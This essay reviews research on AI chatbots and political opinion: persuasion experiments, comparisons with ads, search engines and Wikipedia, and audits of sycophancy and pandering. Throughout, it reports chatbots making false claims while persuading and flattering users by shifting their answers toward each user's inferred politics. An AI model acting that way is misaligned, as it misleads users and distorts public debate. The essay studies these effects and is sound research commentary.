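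Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, give a lower average shift of 2 to 3 points for everyone in the American experiment, including people who already supported the chatbot's candidate. Roughly a third of that shift remained after a month. The shift reached double digits in a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Voters had spent years forming opinions of Trump but probably hadn't thought much about psychedelics. In the experiments with slanted search rankings, the effects were also bigger on questions people hadn't made up their minds about.

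Facts mattered here too. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. Chen and colleagues caution that a ban on facts may make a chatbot worse at conversation in general. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than the others, although they were instructed to stick to the truth.

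Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made some of them wary. An assistant that argued for a candidate without warning might have a larger effect, or it might annoy people enough that they end the conversation.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

The often-reported ratio that chatbots in the American experiment were about four times as effective as television advertising comes from comparing them with advertisements tested on other people in earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues compared the two more directly. In August 2025 they randomly assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues, a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour or lower university fees for illegal immigrants. Of those assigned to immigration, one group watched an unrelated video, another watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds,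 and the rest talked to a chatbot.

The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots argued against the increase and raised the share of people opposed to it by 13.6 points. A technical fault left the rival advertisement blank, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by taking a figure from their own earlier study and adjusting it for differences between the samples. The immigration comparison is therefore more reliable.

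Both comparisons are between single exposures that differ greatly in length. The advertisement took a minute at most, whereas in the median conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, which takes several minutes to read and answer. Per minute of the voter's time, the advertisement on immigration may well have been more persuasive. It could also reach people who weren't looking for political content.

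In November 2025 the same team tested newer models on 6,157 people, again comparing them with a placebo such as an unrelated video, but not with an advertisement. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on its side, first overall and then with each of two kinds of instruction.

| Model | Overall | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
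|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Telling a model to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, even though the wording came from Hackenburg and colleagues' most successful instruction. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 urged people to take concrete action far more than the other models did, which may explain its high score. So using facts is not the most persuasive approach for every model, and a finding about one generation of chatbots may not apply to the next.

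Every model had a larger effect when it argued for the more Democratic position. This could be a feature of the models, but chatbots making the Democratic case always talked to people who opposed it, and those people may have been easier to persuade.

In the first experiment the models always complied when told to persuade, and in the second Claude refused once and discussed both sides instead. Making a model even-handed by default gives little protection when someone else writes its instructions. The researchers ran the models in their own survey software, so the results don't show whether the models would comply as readily in a company's own app.

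### From opinions to signatures

A shift on a rating scale may not affect what anyone does. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the voting system. Anyone who agreed had to enter a name and email address and accept updates from the organization behind the petition. The control group also talked to an AI, but about a neutral subject such as recycling. This is a better comparison than no conversation, because it removes any effect of just having a pleasant chat.

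In September 2025, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In March 2026, with newer models and different instructions, the increase was 19.7 points. The conversations also raised donations a little, by an average of 8 pence in the first experiment.

Telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to collect signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. A chatbot free to mix all the techniques, including asking people to plan when and how they would act, raised it by 23.7. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Much of the effect on behaviour therefore resembles getting supporters to the polls more than converting opponents, and an assistant could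 affect an election that way without changing opinions.

The researchers also report no correlation between the techniques' effects on opinions and their effects on signing. This is weaker evidence than the difference between the two groups of people, because with only eight techniques a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. No group read a written appeal, so the study cannot show whether the chatbot collected more signatures than a good leaflet would have.

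### Canvassers and teachers

People can also answer objections in conversation. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla sent 56 canvassers to the doors of 501 voters in South Florida. In conversations of about ten minutes, the canvassers encouraged voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Prejudice against transgender people fell, and the change lasted at least three months. That change was more durable than any in the chatbot experiments, where more than half the effect had gone after one month.

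When Hackenburg and colleagues told chatbots to use this method, called deep canvassing, they did worse than chatbots simply told to persuade. Perhaps the method depends partly on the listener being a person who has come to the door. Chatbots are better at what canvassers find hard, such as answering any objection with a relevant statistic within seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues think this could make AI more persuasive than even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that this has already happened in written conversation, but canvassers and teachers mostly speak aloud, to people who can see them.

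Teachers have the advantage of a year with the same pupils, which none of these experiments gave the chatbots. But a teacher reaches only a few dozen pupils at a time, and the Florida canvassers managed about nine voters each. The petition researchers held 8,000 conversations in six days, though they paid participants about £12 an hour. Outside an experiment, people aren't paid to talk to a chatbot, and Rand calls getting them to engage with a persuasive bot at all "a high bar to clear".

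## Ordinary answers compared with search results and encyclopedias

Most people who ask an assistant about politics just want information. Without an assistant, they would probably use a search engine or Wikipedia, and those sources influence opinion too. To find out what influence assistants add, researchers have to compare people who read ordinary answers with people who looked up the same thing elsewhere.

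### Research with a chatbot or a search engine

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with search engines in Britain, where about one in eight eligible voters had consulted a chatbot around the 2024 election. Most of the team worked at the AI Security Institute, and one member at Anthropic. They asked 1,147 people to research two issues, picked at random from climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. They used the other two issues to measure how much people's answers changed without any research.

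Participants rated true and false statements about each issue on a seven-point scale before and after their research. The true statements included that the UK's ten warmest years on record had all come since 2002, and the false ones included that 5G mobile networks spread Covid-19. Research made people agree more with the true statements and less with the false ones, by almost the same amount in both groups. On the scale of the team's statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and the gain was only 0.02 larger with a chatbot.

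The uncertainty around that 0.02 runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so a chatbot could have taught people anywhere from a third less to a half more than a search engine. Luettgau and colleagues argue for equivalence partly because this range covers all the differences they had decided in advance to treat as negligible, those from −0.05 to 0.05. The usual test for equivalence requires the uncertainty range to fit inside the negligible one. The trial makes a large difference unlikely, but it can't establish that the two tools are equal. Some of the answer key also looks wrong. The team marked as true the claim that England and Wales have the highest imprisonment rate in Europe, although several countries further east imprison a larger share of their people. Errors like this affect both groups alike, but they add noise that could hide a small difference.

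The trial also measured opinions, such as whether immigration is good for Britain. Researching the issues moved participants toward progressive opinions, and again the shift was almost the same size whether they could choose among many websites or read a chatbot's answers. Perhaps the evidence on these issues tends to favour progressive positions, or perhaps the easiest websites to find do, and the chatbots had learned from many of the same sites. The trial found no sign that the chatbots added a lean of their own, although it could have missed a modest one.

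Two American survey experiments, reported by Taylor and Richey in *AI chatbots and political learning*, had similar results. One covered crime rates and the other vaccine safety. Both assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but about as much as Google users. However, engaging directly with ChatGPT improved people's comprehension of what they had researched, compared with using Google.

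A chatbot may have a clearer advantage when the alternative is a long document. Before California's November 2024 referendums, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (*BallotBot*) gave some voters a chatbot with access to the official voter guide and others a digital version of the guide. The chatbot made people better at answering in-depth questions about the ballot measures. Unlike most assistants, it drew on information that state officials had already checked.

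*The News with ChatGPT* compared GPT-4o, connected to a news database, with Google News in an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India. People who used GPT-4o reported learning more, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones, particularly if they used it as a conversational chatbot. The articles it retrieved may be partly responsible. The paper also collected 592,008 articles that the two systems returned for political queries in eleven countries, and GPT-4o's were less relevant and more controversial than Google's, though slightly less partisan. The chatbots in the British trial did not search the web but answered from their training on issues that people had been writing about for years, which probably helped them.

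### Why an instruction to persuade made no difference

In a follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,711 people to research the same issues with GPT-4o. They told the model to persuade some participants and to flatter others, and left it on its default setting for the rest. Neither instruction changed the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* cites this as one reason to think that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated".

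This result is odd beside the much larger experiments in which chatbots told to persuade moved opinions by several points. GPT-4o was one of those chatbots, and Kobi Hackenburg was a lead researcher on both projects, but the projects measured different things.

For the persuasive version, the researchers told the model to argue for one of two opposing sets of opinions, chosen at random, using only accurate information and logical arguments. For example, it might argue that Britain should make asylum harder to get, or that it should make it easier. Their main outcome was whether participants believed the true statements and rejected the false ones. A chatbot that argues against immigration with accurate facts can leave someone better informed and more hostile to immigration, and the main outcome would measure only the first change.

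The trial's separate questions about opinions should have detected the second, but the analysis probably hid it. Chatbots argued for progressive opinions with about half the participants and for conservative opinions with the other half. If each half moved three points toward its chatbot's side, the average would not change. The statistical model that Luettgau and colleagues describe includes whether a chatbot was instructed to persuade, but not which side it argued for. Hackenburg's persuasion experiments instead measured how far each person moved toward their own chatbot's position.

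Flattery raises the same problem. The researchers gave the model the user's answers to ten opinion questions and told it to be as sycophantic as possible and to treat the user as an expert. If this worked, progressives would become more progressive and conservatives more conservative, leaving the average unchanged. The team did look for signs of extremism, but counted only moves across the midpoint of the scale, so it would have missed people whom flattery pushed further along the side they were already on.

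Studies that measure whether people's views move toward the bias they are exposed to tend to find that they do. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which people divided a public budget after talking to a chatbot with a partisan lean. Democrats who talked to a conservative chatbot took money from education and gave more to veterans and public safety, while Republicans who talked to a liberal one gave more to education and welfare.

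The British follow-up is therefore fairly good evidence that these instructions did not make people believe more falsehoods, but very weak evidence about whether the instructions changed anyone's politics. The participants' task may also have mattered, since they were researching facts, whereas people in the persuasion experiments were discussing an opinion they had just stated.

### A chatbot or Wikipedia

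An answer can be accurate and still lean to one side. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) looked for such a lean in ordinary summaries. Their Yale experiment covered the Seattle General Strike, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, while others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o in a default, deliberately liberal or deliberately conservative version. All then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice.

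Readers answered on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and readers of the default GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57, a gap of 0.1, or 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Compared with Wikipedia readers, those who read the liberal summaries averaged 0.21 higher and those who read the conservative ones averaged 0.11 lower. So GPT-4o's lean without any political instruction had about half the effect of a deliberate liberal slant.

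The default result is fragile, because Shu and colleagues found no significant effect when they looked separately at liberal, moderate and conservative readers. Splitting a sample can easily hide a small effect, but a further analysis found moderate support for there being no effect in each group, which weakens the case for an overall effect. The effect of the deliberately liberal summaries was more robust, appearing in all three groups. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on readers who were already conservative.

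The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show how far Wikipedia moved its own readers. The gap could come from a leftward lean in GPT-4o, a rightward one in these Wikipedia passages, or both. Shu and colleagues have some evidence that it came from GPT-4o, which tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, even when they removed the instruction to answer as a historian and teacher.

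The different outcome measures explain much of the apparent conflict with the British trial. The summaries contained no falsehoods, so a test of factual knowledge would not have revealed a problem, and their readers might even have scored well. In *Generating the Past* (2025), Karell, Shu and colleagues found that people who read AI-written historical summaries remembered more facts than people who read Wikipedia or blog posts by experts.

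Daniel Karell, the 2026 paper's senior author, said in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are modest but "could compound" for people who often use chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the experiment measured opinions only once, right after people read the summaries.

An AI-written encyclopedia can also lean right. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, Elon Musk's rival to it. Many Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's. Among those that did not, Grokipedia's versions were further to the right. The study did not measure effects on readers, but it suggests that AI writing does not inherently lean left.

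### Unfamiliar questions and the chance to look further

Under ranked-choice voting, voters list candidates in order of preference. If no candidate has a majority, the one in last place drops out and those ballots pass to the voters' next choices. Few people have firm views about this system, so it suits an experiment on weakly held opinions. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) had participants look it up with an AI search tool that returned information for or against it, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone.

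The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting. Flattery had a smaller, separate effect, and people who had already come across the voting system were less susceptible to both. People who thought of machines as objective were more susceptible to the slant, but people who already trusted AI were, unexpectedly, less susceptible to it.

Because the researchers chose the bias, the experiment measures how much a biased answer can influence opinion. It doesn't show that assistants normally give biased answers on the subject. But it suggests that a slant would have had little effect on the issues in the British trial, immigration and climate change, since most adults have heard about immigration for years.

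How much else people can read also matters. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 Americans a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of its twelve results, four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from those results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

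The summaries moved attitudes by about 0.4 on a six-point scale, or 8 points out of 100, toward whichever side they took. Everything in them came from the search results on the same page, so choosing which half of that information to repeat was enough to change attitudes. Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, as in the experiment on ranked-choice voting. For summaries that stressed harms, familiarity made no clear difference to attitudes. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes, but not on people's intentions or their support for policies.

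Participants could not click on the results, and half of them finished the whole study in under five minutes. In the British trial, people spent about 18 minutes researching two issues with a chatbot, or 20 with a search engine, and could ask whatever they liked. Someone who has read a one-sided summary of raw milk can correct for it by asking about the risks.

People do check further when they can. Kylan Rutherford, a political scientist at New York University, describes an experiment in Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth* in which participants looked into news stories using either Google or the AI search tool Perplexity. Many Perplexity users also double-checked with Google, which blurred the comparison between the two. Others used Perplexity as a substitute for reading the article they had been given. Checking also has limits, as Leung and Urminsky (2025) found in *The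 narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. People's biased searches could reinforce what they already believed, whether they used Google, ChatGPT or Microsoft's AI-powered Bing.

Rutherford's experiment also suggests that, on obscure subjects, an assistant that weighs its sources can mislead people less than a list of links does. It covered "data voids", subjects on which few reliable pages exist, perhaps because a rumour started that morning. A handful of dubious sites can then supply most of a search engine's first page. Both tools increased belief in false stories on these subjects, but Perplexity did so much less than Google. Among people who used Perplexity effectively, the increase nearly disappeared, though those people may have been more careful to begin with. An assistant can also do more damage than a list of links if someone has slanted what it retrieves.

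### Newer systems

Most of these experiments used models from 2024. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested six later ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with a chatbot for about ten minutes and did not tell the models to persuade anyone. A control group chatted about travel.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the results with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, argues in small groups, questions rival experts and then votes again on the same proposals. Across 65 proposals, the chatbots tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had, while conversations about travel did not. The shifts were small compared with those from chatbots that researchers had told to persuade. About 44 per cent of participants said that the conversation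 had changed their views. The study had no group using a search engine, so reading about the subject might have had the same effect.

The chatbot conversations resembled deliberation only in part. In the original polls, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions narrowed by 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but after the chatbot conversations it was practically unchanged. A private conversation can supply the facts an expert would, but the user doesn't meet anyone from the other party.

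Hewitt and colleagues interpret the shared direction as a sign that the models' influence is broadly desirable. This interpretation depends on accepting the polls as the standard, and they warn that a chatbot might reach the same result in a different way. The comparison with polls is still better evidence than a test of factual knowledge, because it measures opinions and uses a standard other than the researchers' own politics.

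No published experiment has repeated the British comparison with the assistants people use now, which routinely search the web, but one test has compared their answers with ordinary search. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six caught the false premise about the monastery.

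NPR compared chatbots with search by counting only complete failures. An AI answer failed if it never challenged the story, and a search page failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. A page with one good link among several bad ones would have passed, even though a hurried reader might have clicked on a bad one. Chatbots still failed less often. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them, so their advantage came mostly from how they handled their sources. For example, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers for a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media.

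Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and they do all concern foreign propaganda, where one answer is plainly right. On broader questions the chatbots have done worse. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Newer models have not always been better. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading tools repeated false news claims 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) reported that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk 24 per cent of pro-China false claims, but that test used a different set of claims, so its result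 can't be compared directly with the earlier figures.

The AI summaries above search results did worst in NPR's comparison with search. They debunked the false stories more often than not, but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links below did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually did not debunk them. Summaries also rarely repeated a falsehood with a warning, as chatbots sometimes did. Even those warnings are of limited help. When Meta's assistant repeated a false report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, it did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

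## Whether everyone gets the same answer

An editor gives readers on the left and right the same front page. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so it could give two people different accounts of the same question. If it gives everyone much the same account, it resembles the network newscasts that Matthews had in mind. If it fits the account to each person's politics, it may mostly repeat people's own views to them. Researchers published evidence for both possibilities in March 2026.

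### A pull toward the middle

The argument that everyone gets the same answer rests largely on Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times column, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He took tens of thousands of survey answers on policy and social beliefs and estimated how conversations with Grok, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek would change those opinions. Language Log identifies the data as coming from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans.

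According to a hostile review in UnHerd (2026) by the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch, Burn-Murdoch used language models in place of real users. He gave half of them beliefs taken from the survey and had them all discuss politics with each chatbot. He then calculated each simulated user's new opinion as a weighted average of its starting position (80 per cent) and the chatbot's reply (20 per cent).

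Suppose a scale runs from 0 on the far left to 100 on the far right. Two users start at 90 and 10, and both get an answer at 45. The first ends up at 81 and the second at 17, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 64.

Burn-Murdoch found that Grok pulled people toward the centre-right and the other three chatbots pulled them toward the centre-left, but all four moved hardliners on both sides away from the extremes. This held even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics. They also almost never agreed that elections had been rigged or that vaccines cause autism, beliefs that are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

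The averaging produces much of this result by itself. Whenever a chatbot's position is less extreme than the user's, the formula moves the user toward the middle. It cannot represent someone who rejects the answer, or who becomes surer of a view because the chatbot agreed with it. Rosen-Birch adds that Burn-Murdoch justified the 20 per cent weight with the large British persuasion experiments, in which researchers had told the chatbots to change people's minds. The column is therefore decent evidence of the positions chatbots take, but weak evidence of how they affect people's views.

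What counts as extreme also matters. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a blog post by a left-wing critic who questioned Burn-Murdoch online, reports that the survey data accentuated differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the far-left end of the scale was essentially Barack Obama's position. On such a scale, someone who moves away from the far-left end has not necessarily moved away from the fringe.

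Two people who reveal nothing about themselves can still get answers with different political slants if they use different assistants. In a Washington Post test reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.5 gave only a left-leaning argument 80 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 per cent for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 7 per cent of the time and otherwise gave both sides. The test used short answers, as Digital Trends points out, so longer replies might have differed less.

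### Answers that follow the user

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model to play the users, but measured how the chatbots' replies changed. Its five characters ranged from a populist right-wing activist to a progressive one, and each had a confrontational, curious or sympathetic manner. They discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Grok, arguing for their views without naming their ideology. They stopped when they judged that they had won the chatbot over or never would.

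The chatbot moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. This figure needs careful interpretation because the main test of agreement was the simulated user's own verdict, and parts of each character's position were easy to accept. The mainstream conservative thought voter ID was a reasonable safeguard, and the progressive thought vaccines were a public good. A chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself.

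Each conversation ended with the same questions, so differences between those answers are harder to explain away. Asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT answered with a flat "no" about 60 to 70 per cent of the time for the furthest-right character, but more than 85 per cent of the time for centrists and liberals. In the other replies it typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence. So ChatGPT mostly reported the same facts, but with varying certainty. Its answers on the cause of global warming and the safety of vaccines hardly varied with the user's politics.

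The chatbots also recommended different reading to different characters. Both recommended more conservative news sources to conservatives and more liberal ones to liberals, though Grok suggested Fox News to a wider range of characters than ChatGPT did. The progressive activist received 98 per cent of Grok's recommendations of the left-wing writer Naomi Klein, and the right-wing populist received 66 per cent of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell.

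Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a ceiling, because real people express their politics less clearly and consistently than these characters did. So they also looked at 7,674 real conversations, mostly much shorter, between the public and older versions of ChatGPT. They counted politically coded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). For every point the user's score rose, ChatGPT's rose by about a third of a point. This suggests that the effect exists outside the simulation but is weaker there. Repeating someone's terms can be ordinary politeness, though, and doesn't mean taking their side.

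### One sentence about politics

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) used much less conversation in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. In April 2026 they asked six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. They sometimes added a sentence before the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Then they checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans.

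| What the asker said about their politics | Share of questions on which the models answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 to 77 per cent |
| Progressive Democrat | 85 to 93 per cent |
| Conservative Republican | 14 to 43 per cent |

The conservative sentence moved the models' answers about eight times as far as the progressive one, measured by the average distance between those answers and the answers of each party's supporters. Measured by the shares in the table, the ratio is closer to three. This is probably because the models already answered like Democrats and had little room to move further left. The models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right, which fits this explanation, but six models are too few to rule out chance.

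A sentence like that could also work as an instruction, since someone who writes "as a conservative Republican" may seem to be requesting a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this by asking the models which answer the person wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time, so they seem to treat the questioner as liberal-leaning by default. Törnberg and Schimmel think that following an implied request explains part of the shift, but not all of it. The models also had to reply with a single letter, which left no room for the balanced answer that a developer's rules might call for.

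People who give no hint of their politics get much the same answer from a chatbot. The answers barely changed when the questioner was a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American". One sentence revealing the user's politics was enough to change them, but further conversation added little. Bisbee and colleagues scored how similar the chatbot's text was to the user's, and most scores fell between 0.65 and 0.80. Each extra turn added about 0.0016, so ten turns would add less than 0.02. Most of the convergence came early, in conversations with the far-right character.

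The answer a user gets seems to depend on whether the model can tell where they stand. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. The models reflected a person's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately from those conversations. Stored user profiles had a broader effect, raising general agreeableness by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. An assistant with memory may therefore have plenty of context even for a ten-word question, and people could get the same answer less often as more of them leave memory switched on.

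Models also differ in which clues about the user they respond to. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models either a description of the user's political type or an opinion the user had expressed. Some models responded more to the description and others to the opinion, and combining the two usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. One assistant might shift its answers toward a café owner's politics when she calls herself a conservative, while another might do so only after she complains about her wage bill.

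### Firm on facts, flexible on abortion

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) is the widest test so far, covering 7,500 conversations across six systems. Each simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept to their position whoever was asking. On abortion, OpenAI's system agreed with every kind of user, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude gave a position to 35 per cent of strongly conservative users, without siding with them, and to almost no one else. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals a centrist answer.

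Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza, and every system agreed with the user. The systems that held back on abortion could therefore flatter users, and their restraint came from how their developers had trained or instructed them. So whether people get the same answer depends on the topic, the company behind the assistant and what they reveal about themselves. On the minimum wage, an assistant's account of the evidence on jobs would probably vary less between users than its judgement about whether higher pay is worth the drawbacks.

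Burn-Murdoch's result and the pandering audit can both be right, because an assistant can lean toward each user and still be more moderate than a hardliner. In the earlier example, suppose the chatbot answers at 60 for the user on the right and at 30 for the one on the left. By Burn-Murdoch's formula they end up at 84 and 14. They are then 70 points apart, further than if both had heard the same answer but closer than when they began.

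People with opposing views would move apart only if the assistant took a more extreme position than theirs, or if its agreement hardened their views. The best check is an experiment on real people. In the one Hewitt and colleagues ran, the conversations left the gap between Democrats and Republicans almost unchanged. This is some evidence against both convergence and polarization, at least over a single conversation.

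### Flattery and advertising

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study polarization at Northwestern University, reply directly to the Financial Times column. They expect AI to worsen polarization because of how companies make money. In 2009 Facebook replaced its chronological feed with one sorted by popularity, because its advertising revenue depended on how long people stayed. Divisive posts held attention, so the feed amplified them, although nobody at the company had set out to polarize anyone.

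Brady and Finkel see the same thing beginning with assistants. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks its annualized advertising revenue had passed $100 million, from over 600 advertisers. The company says that advertisements do not influence the answers. Brady and Finkel think this misses the point, because a company that earns money from attention will tend to design its product to keep people talking, and people talk longer to something that agrees with them. They also object that the encouraging studies, in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, used chatbots designed to challenge the user.

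Brady and Finkel's argument is a prediction, and they offer no evidence that advertising has changed an assistant's answers. OpenAI released and withdrew its over-agreeable GPT-4o update before ChatGPT carried any advertisements, so flattery has at least one other cause, probably the human ratings used in training. As Williams argues, customers who pay for accurate work also put pressure on companies to avoid flattery. Social media makes opponents seem worse than they are partly by filling the screen with their angriest posts, which an assistant that agrees with its user doesn't do. Researchers could test the prediction by tracking whether the free version of an assistant, with advertisements, becomes more agreeable than the paid one.

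In Egorov and Sonin's mathematical model, an AI flatters people by tilting its advice toward what they would like to believe. People who expect this can discount the flattery, but they still learn less because the answers track the facts less closely. People who don't expect it take the AI's agreement as evidence that they are right. Many people may not expect it, since Stanford (2026) reports that participants in one experiment rated flattering and non-flattering chatbots as objective equally often.

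### Whose view the user hears

An assistant that agrees with its users spreads less of its developer's view, because agreeing with both camps leaves average opinion roughly unchanged. On Törnberg and Schimmel's figures, an even mix of declared progressives and conservatives would get Democratic-sounding answers to very roughly 60 per cent of questions, compared with 70 to 77 per cent for people who didn't state their politics. The pandering audit therefore eases the worry about concentration, whereas Burn-Murdoch's finding adds to it.

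But accommodating users weakens a developer's influence only if the assistant does it evenly, and the developer controls how the assistant treats each kind of user. When Timoneda compared two releases of Grok, the older one accommodated both sides on abortion, while the newer one accommodated only conservatives. An owner who wanted to move opinion could build an assistant that agrees with one side and argues with the other, and each user would see only their own conversation. An editor can't easily do the same, because anyone can buy the paper and read what the other side is reading.

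### Search results and classrooms

Search engines personalize too, but users' politics made little difference to the Google results that Robertson and colleagues recorded. People also get different pages when they type different words, but each page is the same for everyone. A café owner and a cleaner who open a union's briefing on wages see the same text, and either can send the other the link. An assistant can change the emphasis and certainty of its answer from one person to the next.

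A teacher is a closer comparison. People routinely adjust what they say to their listeners, and Törnberg and Schimmel liken the models to survey respondents who give different answers depending on who seems to be asking. A teacher in a town full of small businesses might introduce the minimum wage with the example of a café owner, while one in an industrial city might start with a cleaner. But the teacher adjusts to a whole class rather than to each pupil. Pupils who disagree hear the same lesson and one another's objections, and they all sit the same examination.

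Assistants could give everyone a similar starting point, much as a common textbook does. Cen, who worked on an MIT study of chatbots' answers about elections, told Fortune (2025) that it might be better to begin with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the user shape the conversation from there. Even then, a single sentence about a user's politics might be enough to make the answers differ again.

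## Whether asking the question protects the user

Even an assistant that adapts to its user has to wait for a question, which sceptics see as a good reason to worry less about assistants than about editors or teachers. A newspaper puts a wage bill on its front page, where people who bought the paper for the football will see it. A teacher covers the minimum wage with a class that the law requires to be there. The user of an assistant chooses whether to ask about the minimum wage, what to ask, and when to stop.

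Users choose whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop, and each choice offers some protection. Because they choose whether to ask, an assistant mostly reaches people with some interest in the subject, who tend to know more about it and to be harder to persuade. Because they choose what to ask, an assistant can't make an issue seem important by returning to it day after day, as a newspaper can. They can also stop, ask for the other side or read something else, whereas a pupil has to write the assigned essay.

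None of this separates assistants from search engines, where the user also types first. Granka defended Google on the same grounds in 2010. The contrast with editors is also limited, because someone who turns on the news on election night has chosen the topic too. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, 71 per cent of people who learned the results mainly from television said they had gone looking for them, compared with 91 per cent of those who learned them mainly from search engines, according to *TV led for older adults following midterm results* (2026).

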